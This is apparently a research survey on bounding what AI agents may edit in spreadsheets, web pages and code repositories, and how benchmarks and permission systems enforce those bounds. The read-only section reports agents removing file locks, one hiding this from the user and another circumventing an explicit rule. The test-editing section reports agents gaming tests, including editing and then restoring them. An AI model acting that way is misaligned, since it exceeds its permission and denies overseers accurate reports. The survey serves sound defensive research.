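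Blocking one way to make a change does little if another stays open. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out who could cause each one under 13 configurations. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it a command line. In both this mode and the normal building mode, the agent could cause the same 537 outcomes without the user's help. Gemini's planning mode removes the command line, which reduced the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

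Six of the 599 outcomes involve spreadsheets, and all six specify what must stay the same. One requires changing two cells from 10 and 0 to 7 and 3 in a single step without changing a "control cell", which here means a cell the edit should not affect, not a control total like D1. Another requires changing one cell while preserving all other cells, formulas, formatting and sharing permissions. A third requires adding a SUM formula and checks both its text and its result, so a typed number would not count.

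These six outcomes are useful models for edit contracts. In Codex's Full Access mode, the agent could bring about all 599 outcomes alone, including these six, so it was able to make an edit without changing anything else. But Chen, Jing and colleagues did not measure how often agents make other changes as well.

### How benchmarks treat the rest of the workbook

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests what an agent does when a careless edit would cause damage. The researchers made 45 riskier versions of 40 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. They kept the instructions the same but changed the files or settings so that a tempting shortcut would harm something, while leaving a safe way to complete each task.

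Nine of these versions are spreadsheet tasks, and the researchers label three of them as risks of overbroad edits. In the first, the agent has to fill the blank cells in B1:E30 with the value above and leave everything else alone. The researchers added other columns and hidden regions with notes, attendance flags and more blank cells. In the second, the agent has to copy ID numbers into a new column and pad them to seven digits, next to extra columns, including a hidden one. In the third, the agent has to turn a table's rows into columns, but the selection on the screen also includes a row of attendance figures that the agent should not use.

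OSGuard's evaluator checks the original task and added conditions about what the agent had to preserve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the requested task in all 45 runs, but in 17 (37.8%) it broke at least one of the added conditions. OSWorld's original checks would have counted all 45 runs as successes. The researchers had chosen tasks whose original versions the agent could complete, so lack of basic skill does not explain the failures.

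A second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then reviewed each action before it took effect. The number of unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. The reviewer made one unsafe run safe, stopped another, and also stopped a run that had been safe without it. In a separate test on 324 individual actions, the same reviewer judged 79.9% correctly overall, but only half of the 58 from the riskier tasks. It judged each action from the instruction, a screenshot and a text description of the screen, whereas the evaluator could inspect the result directly.

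These results don't show how often agents make overbroad edits to spreadsheets. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan don't report a separate figure for those edits, and three tasks would be too few to estimate one. They tested only one agent.

SpreadsheetBench, a widely used set of 912 tasks based on questions from online forums, checks only whether every cell in a designated region matches the reference answer. If that region contained only cell B5, an agent could correct the formula there, erase column D and still pass.

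Gao and colleagues used a verified set of 400 SpreadsheetBench tasks, of which 315 counted toward the final score. Their rewritten instructions raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 72.6% to 84.7%. The new instructions also told the agent to edit only the intended cells and not to replace formulas with their current values, but the accuracy score doesn't show whether the agent obeyed.

The grader also got new instructions to rely mainly on a cell-by-cell comparison of the input and output workbooks, and to count damage to unrelated cells as a defect even when the requested change was correct. This covers far more than SpreadsheetBench's own scoring does. But the grader gives a single score from 0 to 10, and a correct change with serious damage elsewhere gets 4 to 6, the same as a partly completed task. So the score alone doesn't show whether the agent exceeded its authority or left work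 undone.

Gao and colleagues tested the grader on 95 pairs of workbooks, each with one that passed SpreadsheetBench's scoring and one that failed. The grader's agreement with that scoring rose from 71.9% to 72.8%, which is within the variation between repeated runs. This test can't show whether the grader got better at finding collateral changes, because SpreadsheetBench's scoring ignores them and a grader could lose points for correctly marking down a damaged workbook.

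### Free code and narrow spreadsheet tools

The Excel agent in DUET edits a workbook by writing small programs, so it can make a very wide range of changes. Chi and colleagues tested whether spreadsheet-specific tools work better than code alone. They used a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on SpreadsheetBench.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0% |
| With spreadsheet-specific instructions and tools to run code and recalculate | 15.6% |
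| With six more spreadsheet tools | 19.3% |
| With further training on spreadsheet tasks | 23.4% |

The six additional tools inspect a range, find cells, fill in formulas, clear a range, delete rows and delete columns. Chi and colleagues explain that a small model easily makes mistakes when it has to program these operations itself. For example, deleting a row shifts the addresses of the rows below it, and the model may confuse emptying a cell with deleting its row. The model also had instructions to make the smallest necessary edit, check the result and make only one change at a time.

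The tools made the model more accurate, but they did not limit what it could change. It could still run code whenever the other tools did not suit the task. Training rewarded the model only for getting the target region right, so it was not penalized for damage elsewhere. Domain-Spreadsheet, the researchers' own set of 1,660 tasks from fields such as finance and human resources, used the same kind of scoring. Training raised the success rate on those tasks from 8.4% to 17.2%.

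The gain in accuracy may also be smaller for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved most of its SpreadsheetBench tasks with free code. Gao and colleagues used a different selection of tasks, though, so the figures are not directly comparable.

For the bookkeeper's task, a narrow edit surface would be a single writing tool that accepts only a new formula for B5 and rejects a typed value such as 250. The agent could still run any code on a separate copy of the workbook to find the fault.

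Neither study tested such a restriction, so the number of valid repairs it would block is unknown. If the bookkeeper had copied the wrong figure from the bank statement, D1 would need to change, and no correct formula in B5 could make the check pass. A safe failure would then be the right result, and the bookkeeper could recheck the statement.

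## Website accessibility fixes: repairs that satisfy the checker and harm the page

Web pages, like spreadsheets, contain information that most people never see. Developers write pages in HTML, which marks each piece of content as a heading, an image, a button and so on. An image can include *alternative text*, a description that a screen reader (a program that reads pages aloud) speaks in place of the picture. If it is missing, a blind visitor may not learn what a shop is selling, and sighted visitors won't notice the problem.

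The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) turn such needs into testable criteria. Images need a text alternative, and buttons should measure at least 24 by 24 pixels. Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 with its background, on a scale from 1:1 for identical colors to 21:1 for black on white. Programs such as axe-core, WAVE and IBM's Accessibility Checker test many of these criteria automatically.

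*From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of a million home pages that found accessibility violations on 95.9% of them, with an average of 56.1 errors per page. Few site owners will correct that many errors by hand, so automatic repair is attractive.

The checker is the validator here, and it has large gaps. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) explains that a checker can confirm that an image has alternative text but not that the text describes the image. WebAIM, the organization behind the survey, warns that a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible. Wanscher and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the guidelines themselves (WCAG 2.0) covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered.

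### How the count can fall while the page gets worse

Suppose the small online shop has these three lines on a product page:

```
<img src="kettle.jpg">
<p style="color: #999">No refunds after 14 days.</p>
<button aria-label="Buy for $50">Buy for $45</button>
```

The image has no alternative text. The refund rule is pale gray on white, with a contrast of about 2.8:1. The button shows the discounted price, but its `aria-label`, the name a screen reader announces, still gives the old one. Some checkers report this mismatch because people who control a computer by voice say the words they see on the button. That makes three violations, and this repair removes them all:

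```
<img src="kettle.jpg" alt="Steel kettle with a black handle">
<p style="color: #595959">No refunds after 14 days.</p>
<button aria-label="Buy for $45">Buy for $45</button>
```

So does this one:

```
<img src="kettle.jpg" alt="image">
<p style="color: #999" hidden>No refunds after 14 days.</p>
<button aria-label="Buy for $50">Buy for $50</button>
```

The image now has a useless description. The refund rule is now hidden from the screen, and checkers generally skip hidden text. The button's two prices now match, but customers see the wrong price. If the owner gave permission to change only descriptions, labels and text colors, hiding the rule and changing the price went beyond that permission, so this is a false success.

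Models do make repairs that satisfy the checker and harm the page. Fathallah and colleagues compared AccessGuru, their repair system, with three simpler ways of prompting a model. The simpler methods often removed a faulty element instead of correcting it. In one case, the model received 16 HTML elements and returned 9. The simpler methods also sometimes fixed poor contrast by turning everything black and white.

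AccessGuru did not show these faults, but its edits can still include changes that the repair doesn't need. One published example adds a label to a newsletter button and also changes the button's class from `subscribe-button` to `subscribe`. A site's design rules and scripts use class names to find elements, so renaming the class can remove the button's styling or stop the button from working, and the checker would not flag it.

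### A style sheet that leaves the site's code alone

One way to limit the damage is to keep the agent away from the site's files. Wanscher and colleagues built a browser extension that does this with a *style sheet*, a list of rules written in CSS that control how a page looks, including its colors, text sizes and spacing. The extension collects the page's existing rules, selects the most influential ones and uses a language model on the reader's own computer to write additional rules. It then adds the model's style sheet on top of the site's own.

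The model can edit only the added style sheet, not the HTML or the site's own CSS rules. Removing the sheet restores the original page. The site's owner doesn't have to cooperate, since the change affects only one reader's view.

But the added rules can override the site's own and shrink a button, turn a readable heading pale or hide a paragraph. Comparing the site's files would show no difference, because the harm exists only in the page the browser displays. The reader can undo the harm only after noticing it, and a missing refund deadline is hard to notice.

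To measure the harm as well as the benefit, Wanscher and colleagues chose ten commercial sites with many violations and ten sites known for good accessibility, such as gov.uk and Wikipedia. They ran six small open-weight models once on each site. An evaluator counted violations of 18 criteria before and after each run. One model, StarCoder2, never produced a usable style sheet. The other five gave these results:

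| Sites | Trials | Improved | Got worse | No net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many violations | 50 | 10 | 6 | 34 |
| Already accessible | 50 | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 20 | 56 |

On the accessible sites, the extension did harm as often as good. Without those sites, it would have looked mildly helpful. The worst trial added four violations to an accessible page, while no trial removed more than two. A careless change can do more damage to a page that already works well. The difference in harm between the accessible sites and the others could be due to chance (p = 0.078), and only one person scored the pages.

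Most improvements concerned text size and line height, which a single broad rule can set for a whole page. The models broke contrast about as often as they fixed it. They had only part of the style rules' text to work from, so they had to guess which text would appear on which background. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current large models would do.

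### Audit, inject and verify

Wanscher and colleagues concluded that the extension needed to check every change on the displayed page, so they built a repair loop. The loop audits the page for violations and requests a style sheet. If the reply is valid CSS, the loop injects it, audits the page again, and keeps or removes the sheet according to a fixed rule. After a rejection, it sends a new request listing the failed checks, for up to three attempts.

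Let n(S) be the number of violations on the page before the change and T(S) the set of violation types, with S′ for the page afterwards. The rule is:

Accept = (n(S′) < n(S)) AND (T(S′) ⊆ T(S))

In words, the total must fall and no new type of violation may appear.

The researchers tested the loop on 42 pages they had made in English, Danish and German. They planted 57 faults across 30 of the pages, such as low contrast, tiny text and buttons that were too small, and left the other 12 clean. The auditor found all 57 faults and raised no false alarms.

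Wanscher and colleagues then tested the acceptance rule with scripts that supplied prepared style sheets in place of a model. One script always sent harmful CSS, and the loop rejected all 126 of its attempts, three on each page. Another sent the known fixes, and the loop repaired all 30 faulty pages. These results show that the loop applies its rule correctly, but not how often a model would produce an acceptable repair. The team has not yet reported any runs with models.

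The loop guarantees that an accepted change lowers the total number of violations found by its own checks, but it doesn't track which elements have them, so an accepted change can still break an element that was fine before. Suppose a page has five buttons that are too small and one paragraph that is too pale. A style sheet enlarges the buttons but makes a second paragraph too pale. The total falls from six to two and no new type of violation appears, so the loop accepts the change, although some readers can no longer read the second paragraph.

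Hiding the shop's refund rule would probably pass as well. It removes the contrast violation because axe-core, which the auditor uses to check contrast, ignores hidden text. Like a conformance check, the loop compares the page before and after a repair, but it compares only violations. It has no information about which content the reader needs or which parts the agent may change. Wanscher and colleagues acknowledge that harmful repairs can pass the checks, so they keep human spot checks of accepted repairs.

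The rule also blocks some useful changes. If the checker finds no problems on a page, the total can't fall, so the loop rejects every edit, including a switch to a typeface that a dyslexic reader would find easier to read.

### When the model may edit the page itself

A style sheet can't add alternative text or correct a button's label, because both are part of the HTML. Other systems therefore let the model edit more.

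In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.5 308 HTML files to repair. With a single attempt per file, 99.7% of the results were valid HTML and 80.2% had fewer accessibility violations than before. The average number of violations per file fell from 3.98 to 1.68, but only 25.7% of the files ended up with none.

The researchers also compared each page's structure before and after the fixes and found that the model had preserved it in only 68.2% of files. So in at least 12% of files, the violation count fell but the structure changed. Some of those changes were probably necessary, because the most common violation was content outside a *landmark*, a labeled region such as the main text or the navigation menu, and correcting it can require new elements around the content.

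Other changes created new violations. On one news page, the total rose from 17 to 24. In several places, the model had applied `aria-hidden`, which tells screen readers to skip an element, to a section with working buttons. A blind person using a keyboard can still land on such a button, but the screen reader may not announce it.

Letting the model try up to three times raised the cost by 52% without improving the results. Oyelayo and colleagues suggest that the feedback was too general to help. Retries worked better in *A11YRepair* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Their tool edits a project's source files and groups related violations so that one fix doesn't undo another. On ten projects, three rounds with fresh reports from the checker raised the share of violations fixed from 75.4% to 87.5%, and the number of new violations fell from 171 to 55.

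Huang and colleagues then inspected the final repairs by hand and found six regressions that the checker had missed. Five were contrast fixes that had changed the meaning of a color, for example in a menu where a different shade shows which item the pointer is on. The checker couldn't detect this without operating the menu. The sixth was a small change in spacing. Six is few among more than 2,000 repairs, but the inspectors may have missed others.

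By the time of the study, developers of real projects had merged 61 of the fixes they were offered. One developer rejected a contrast fix because the design called for fainter text. The fix satisfied the guideline, but the site's appearance was the developer's decision.

*Automated LLM-Based Accessibility Remediation* (Fernández-Navarro and Chicano, 2026) describes a tool with different limits for two kinds of site. For 12 ordinary websites, the tool patched a temporary copy in the browser. For six projects built with Angular, a framework for interactive web applications, it permanently changed the source files, including the program code. The tool discarded a fix if a new scan still found the violation or the project no longer compiled.

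To fix contrast on the ordinary sites, the researchers prompted the model to "Adjust ONLY the text color" and leave backgrounds and layout alone. The limit was sensible, but it was only an instruction, and a repeat scan would not flag a changed background if the contrast was good. The researchers therefore compared the pages by eye and found small layout shifts on two of the 12 sites.

| Study | What the model may edit | Where the edit goes | Result |
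|---|---|---|---|
| Wanscher and colleagues | One added style sheet | The reader's browser | 24 of 100 trials better, 20 worse |
| Fathallah and colleagues | The HTML of a faulty element | A separate snippet, not merged into the page | Severity score down by up to 84% |
| Oyelayo and colleagues | A whole HTML file | A repaired copy | 80.2% of files improved |
| Fernández-Navarro and Chicano, websites | Faulty elements on the page | A temporary copy | 80% of violations fixed |
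| Fernández-Navarro and Chicano, Angular | HTML, program code and styles | The project's source files | 86% of violations fixed |
| Huang and colleagues, 60 projects | Source files across a project | The project's source files | 76.8% of violations fixed, 679 new ones |

The studies used different models, checkers and pages, so their results are not comparable. The table shows how much the consequences of a mistake vary. A bad style sheet affects one reader until that reader removes it, whereas a bad edit to a source file reaches every visitor once the owner publishes it. None of the studies had a contract listing the text, prices or links the model had to preserve.

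### The order against accessiBe

Companies already sell automatic fixes to site owners. One of them, accessiBe, offered a plug-in called accessWidget, and the law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement that promised WCAG compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint against the company, alleging that the plug-in had failed to make basic parts of some sites accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images.

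The FTC approved a final settlement with accessiBe in April 2025. According to the agency, the company must pay $1 million and may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. The order also covers reviews the company had presented as independent. It does not ban automatic repair or limit what a tool may change on a page. But a seller who cited a falling violation count as proof of compliance would have a weak case, because checkers miss so much.

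### A contract for fields

For the shop's page, a contract could name the individual fields that an agent may change:

```
may change:    alternative text of images
               aria-labels, if they contain the visible text
               text color, except where a color has a meaning
must stay:     visible text, including prices and legal text
               page addresses and the targets of links
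               which elements are visible, and their order
               background colors, class names and scripts
person reads:  every new description
```

Page addresses are on the protected list because bookmarks and other sites' links depend on them. An agent that replaced an unclear address with a descriptive one could break all those links.

The conformance check has to open both versions of the page in a browser and compare the visible text, link targets and colors. It should repeat the comparison with menus open and error messages showing, because most of the silent regressions in Huang and colleagues' audit occurred in those states. Comparing files alone would miss an added style sheet that hides the refund rule.

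This contract rejects the shop's bad repair because a paragraph has disappeared and a visible price has changed. It would not reject `alt="image"` or a description that promised free delivery, because the agent may edit that field. A field-level contract controls only where the agent writes, so somebody still has to read the new descriptions.

A narrower tool can enforce part of the contract in advance. If the only way to fix contrast is a tool that accepts an element and a new text color, the agent can't use it to hide a paragraph or change a background. The agent could still choose a color that matches the background, but the contrast check would catch that.

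The contract also blocks some legitimate repairs. It doesn't allow new elements, so the agent can't add a missing landmark if that means wrapping the content in a new element. The owner could permit this in a separate contract that requires the text and its order to stay the same.

### Letting an agent draft but not publish

Many owners edit their sites through a content management system, which stores text, images and prices in a database and builds the pages from them. These systems already have accounts with limited rights, and some now apply the same limits to agents.

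Strapi's *MCP server*, the documentation for one such system, describes separate permissions for creating, updating and publishing content. An agent without permission to publish doesn't receive the publishing tool. The owner can also restrict individual fields, so a tool for updating products can leave out the price and the page address. Strapi checks the permissions again each time the agent uses a tool. It can also keep a draft alongside the published version, so an agent can prepare a correction to a live page and leave a person to publish it.

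Strapi stores an image's alternative text in its media library, and the permission to edit that text also lets the agent delete images permanently. The deletion tool only simulates a deletion by default, but the agent can switch the simulation off. There is no trash folder, and the tool doesn't check whether a page still uses the image. The media tools also have no draft stage. To have an agent write descriptions safely, an owner would need a tool that changes only the text, or would have to enter the agent's proposed descriptions by hand.

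Text color is usually set in the site's code, outside the content system. A contract that allows changes to both descriptions and contrast may therefore need to be enforced in both places.

WordPress.com began to let agents write to sites in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that an agent has the same rights as the account it uses, so one with a Contributor account can write drafts but not publish them. Deleted pages and images stay in the trash for 30 days. A Contributor account suits new articles better than repairs, because it can't edit a page that is already live. An agent that repairs live pages needs an account with more rights, which can usually publish too.

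The remaining protection is then approval of each change. According to CMSWire, WordPress.com requires the user's approval before every change, and the owner can switch each of 19 operations on or off. But Anthropic's *WordPress*, a page about connecting Claude to these sites, says owners can choose whether the agent asks first or goes ahead on its own. An owner who lets it go ahead gives up the review that would catch a useless description or a missing refund rule.

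Software that enforces a draft-only limit can also fail. *Agent Abilities for MCP* (Amir, 2026), a small WordPress plug-in for controlling agents, lists a July 2026 fix for a bug that published a post when the user had asked for a draft. Before relying on the limit, owners can test it by asking the agent to draft a harmless page and checking whether that page appears on the public site.

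## Read-only files in code repositories: written rules, file permissions and enforced limits

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants an agent to fix the discount function without changing the `tests` folder. The owner may call the folder "read-only", but programmers use that term for three different kinds of protection.

| Kind of read-only | What it is | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A sentence in the agent's instructions | Nobody needs to, because it doesn't block anything |
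| File permission | A setting that makes the computer refuse changes to a file | Any program that runs under the account that owns the file |
| Enforced limit | A check that runs outside the agent's account | Only the person or account in charge of the check |

Coding agents usually get written rules from a text file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. File permissions are stronger and work well against accidental edits. But an agent on a developer's computer normally runs under the developer's own account, so it can change the permissions of any file the developer owns.

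Without a written rule, an agent that gets a permission error also has to guess the reason for it. Somebody may have locked the file on purpose, or a faulty installation may have set the wrong permissions.

### What three models did with a locked file

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how agents respond to a read-only error. They took 100 real coding sessions from 41 public repositories and cut each one off partway. The model under test then took over as the agent for up to three exchanges, while a language model played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands. The task required changing a particular file, and the agent got a read-only error when it tried.

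The researchers counted a session if the agent did anything to make the file writable or to make the change another way. The three models did so in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, with GPT-5.6 Terra at the top of that range. The models mostly treated the error as an obstacle, using phrases such as "need to clear" and "let me fix". In one session, Terra recognized that the lock was deliberate, but it described removing the lock as routine maintenance and never mentioned it to the user.

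The researchers then repeated the test with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer acted against the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. The first two models had probably mistaken the error for a fault, since they respected the lock once a rule confirmed it. That can't fully explain Kimi K3's behavior, because in one session it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it. In a milder case, it tried to change the permission, then reread the rule and put its code in another file instead.

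The test has several limits. A model made up the command results, so there was no real lock, and the figures measure what the agents tried to do, not whether they would have succeeded. The researchers used a simple imitation of Claude Code. All the original sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the three tested models was a Claude model, so each had to continue another model's work. The model that played the user also judged the results, but a person checked ten of its locked-file verdicts and agreed with all eight that could be settled from the transcripts. Zero in 100 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

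### How far a written rule can be relied on

The sharp drop shows that a written rule is worth having, especially since it takes little effort to add. But agents don't always follow one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes it no longer had the instruction because the agent's software had shortened the record of a long session. A more obedient model would not help in the second case. These figures can't show how often agents disobey, because they cover only incidents that people chose to report publicly.

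Agents can also read the same rule differently. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file. One rule required an extra identifier on any request that might be sent twice, such as a payment, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. These two rules conflicted on Dhuri's tasks. Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI added the identifier where the task did not call for it. Its pass rate on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, although its own tests passed. Dhuri accepts that the text of the rules supports Codex CLI's reading.

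Dhuri also put a gate between three of the agents and a simulated online service, using a simple filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. Because of a mistake in the script, Dhuri never ran these tasks with the rules file and no gate, so the study can't show how well the file works alone. The gate's effect doesn't depend on how an agent interprets a written rule, but somebody has to list the forbidden requests in advance.

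### Permission tiers and path checks

Such a list can also cover where an agent may write. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system that assigns every agent to one of five tiers. Ordinary code checks the tiers without using a language model.

| Tier | Typical work | Can edit files | Can run commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing code | No | No |
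| Scribe | Writing documentation | Only in listed folders | No |
| Operations | Managing versions and releases | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist | Writing and analyzing code | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Yes | Yes |

A routine called `validateWritePath` enforces the folder limit for scribes, which are agents that may write only in certain folders. For example, a documentation agent might be allowed to write only in `docs/`. The routine first works out where the requested path leads, since `..` in a path means "go up one folder". If any `..` remains after this step, the path leads out of the project and the routine refuses it. Otherwise, the routine accepts the path only if it begins with an allowed folder.

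```
Requested path                   Leads to                  Result
docs/refunds.md                  docs/refunds.md           allowed
docs/../tests/test_discount.py   tests/test_discount.py    refused
../payroll/staff.csv             ../payroll/staff.csv      refused
```

The order matters because the second path begins with `docs/` as written, so a routine that compared the text first would allow it.

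This check would not protect the shop's tests from the agent that repairs the discount function. The check applies only to the scribe tier, and that agent is a specialist because it writes code. Madatha also blocks certain commands and file locations for all tiers, but that list covers techniques from known attacks on software projects and does not include ordinary edits to tests.

When somebody installs an agent, the system checks its tier and blocks the installation if the agent's definition requests a tool that the tier does not allow. After installation, enforcement depends largely on the coding program. Claude Code rejects tools that are not on the agent's list, but Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce the list. Another check can flag changed files that don't belong to any requirement, but it runs after the edit and relies on the agent to record which files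 it changed for which requirement.

The mechanisms worked as specified when Madatha tested them with planted violations, but the study did not measure how the system affects developers' work. It found that few projects set such limits. Of 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories, fewer than 1% declared permissions, compared with 33% of the files that set up automated workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The comparison is rough because it depends on a program that recognized only 31 genuine declarations.

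### Moving the limit into the file system

OpenCode's planning mode limited the agent's editing tool but not its command line. Zhong and colleagues found the same kind of gap in 77 of their 290 reports. Many coding programs therefore screen commands as well, but the text of a command often doesn't show which files it will change. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves everything that script does.

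Every program has to go through the file system to read or change a file, so a limit there applies however the agent makes the change. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's real file system, and all the agent's commands run inside it.

The user can set a rule for any file or folder. There are five settings: allow everything, ask before any access, ask only before changes, read-only, and deny everything. A folder's rule covers its contents unless a more specific rule overrides it. The shop's owner could use these:

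```
shop/           allow
shop/tests/     read-only
home folder     ask
```

If the agent tries to change a test, it gets an error, as in Lim and Neo's experiment. But here it can't remove the lock, because YoloFS accepts rule changes only from the user. Only the user can answer permission requests, so the agent can't approve its own.

YoloFS also stages all permitted changes, much as RevGuard does for documents, but only the user can commit them. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state.

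The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, such as when a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The real files in those cases were safe only if the user noticed the problem before committing. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than in a large repository.

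A second test measured how often each program interrupted the user. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Program | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both are for the same program and model. YoloFS cut the number of requests by more than half without lowering the success rate. Codex did equally well on both measures, but it often had to run a command twice, first inside its own restricted environment and then outside it.

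Fewer interruptions matter for safety because reviewers tire. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. But this test does not show whether YoloFS leads to better decisions, since a script stood in for the user and approved every request. The tasks also did not test whether an agent could get around a read-only rule.

YoloFS protects whole files and folders, so it can't lock one function in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. It also can't control changes to online services or remote databases.

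### Finding out which permissions a task needs

To write such rules, the owner has to know what access a task needs. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how to find out by removing one permission and checking whether the agent can still do the task. They designed this method to detect malicious instructions in a repository's rules file.

In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The rules file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, removing a different one each time. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the project and includes the upload instruction.

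Let C be the full set of permissions and C⁻ᵖ the same set without permission p. Y and Y⁻ᵖ are the results of the two runs, and A(C) is everything the agent is able to do under C. The test is:

Unnecessary(p) = Pass(Y) AND Pass(Y⁻ᵖ) AND (A(C⁻ᵖ) ⊊ A(C))

The agent must succeed both with and without the permission, and removing the permission must reduce the agent's access. The last condition matters because permissions can overlap. If the agent may read the whole folder, removing its permission to read the archive inside changes nothing, so a successful run doesn't show whether it needed the archive.

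Using GPT-5.5, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rules files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. Every test used the same renaming task, which needs very little access, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other tasks. Publishing a new release, for example, may need permissions that renaming a function does not.

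An owner can't simply remove every permission that Aletheia flags, because an agent with two editing tools can lose either one but still needs the other. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason.

The shop's owner could use the same idea to set write limits, by checking whether the agent can still repair the discount function when it can't edit anything else. Shi and colleagues did not test this use. The owner would also have to stop the agent from editing the tests used to judge the runs, or it could pass by changing them.

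### When the agent can edit the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts. The researchers altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A correct solution would fail, so every pass meant that the agent had violated the specification. When the researchers changed one expected value in tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of them. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54%. On short programming problems with one changed value, it passed 2.9%.

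The researchers also compared three levels of access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only tests did not stop agents from writing code that satisfied a faulty test without following the specification. In this condition, the researchers restored any altered tests before scoring, so edits to them could not affect the score, as in SWE-bench.

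*hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect such shortcuts, provides a newer comparison. Its prompts did not encourage cheating.

| | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3,040 | 4,000 |
| Runs in which the agent edited the tests | 570 | None possible |
| Runs with another shortcut | 23 (0.8%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| All runs with a shortcut | 593 (19.5%) | 37 (0.9%) |

Other shortcuts were about equally rare in both groups, which suggests that agents didn't turn to them when they could no longer edit the tests. This conclusion is tentative because the two groups worked on different problems.

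Newer models may cheat less often by editing tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models short problems from ImpossibleBench and left the tests writable. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. In every case, the model fitted its code to the faulty test and did not edit the test file, so locking the tests would not have prevented these passes.

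A written rule worked much better here. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks with one changed value. Adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced this to 1, and "This session is recorded" reduced it to 6.

Ghosh also found three runs in which Sonnet 5.5 changed a test, ran it and then restored the original. A conformance check at the end of the task would have shown no difference. An enforced read-only rule would have blocked these edits, but Ghosh could detect them only because a program outside the agent's reach had recorded every action.

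An agent with an impossible task also needs an acceptable way to stop. For the shop's owner, a report that the task is faulty would be a safe failure. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let agents report a faulty task to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

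### An agent that can only request changes

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running agents on repositories. GitHub's *Permissions* explains that the agent's job has read-only access by default, so the agent can only request changes, and separate jobs do all the writing.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent that works in an isolated container with restricted internet access. The agent can edit its own copy of the code there, but those edits don't affect the shared repository. To propose them, it submits a structured request, for example to open a pull request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a separate job with the necessary permission then carries out the request. The owner can limit what that job accepts, and the agent has no access to the job's permissions.

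By default, the system refuses changes to certain *protected files*, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists in three groups:

- files that specify which outside software the project uses, such as `package.json` and `pyproject.toml`
- instruction files for the agent, such as AGENTS.md
- everything in the `.github/` and `.agents/` folders, including the settings for automated workflows

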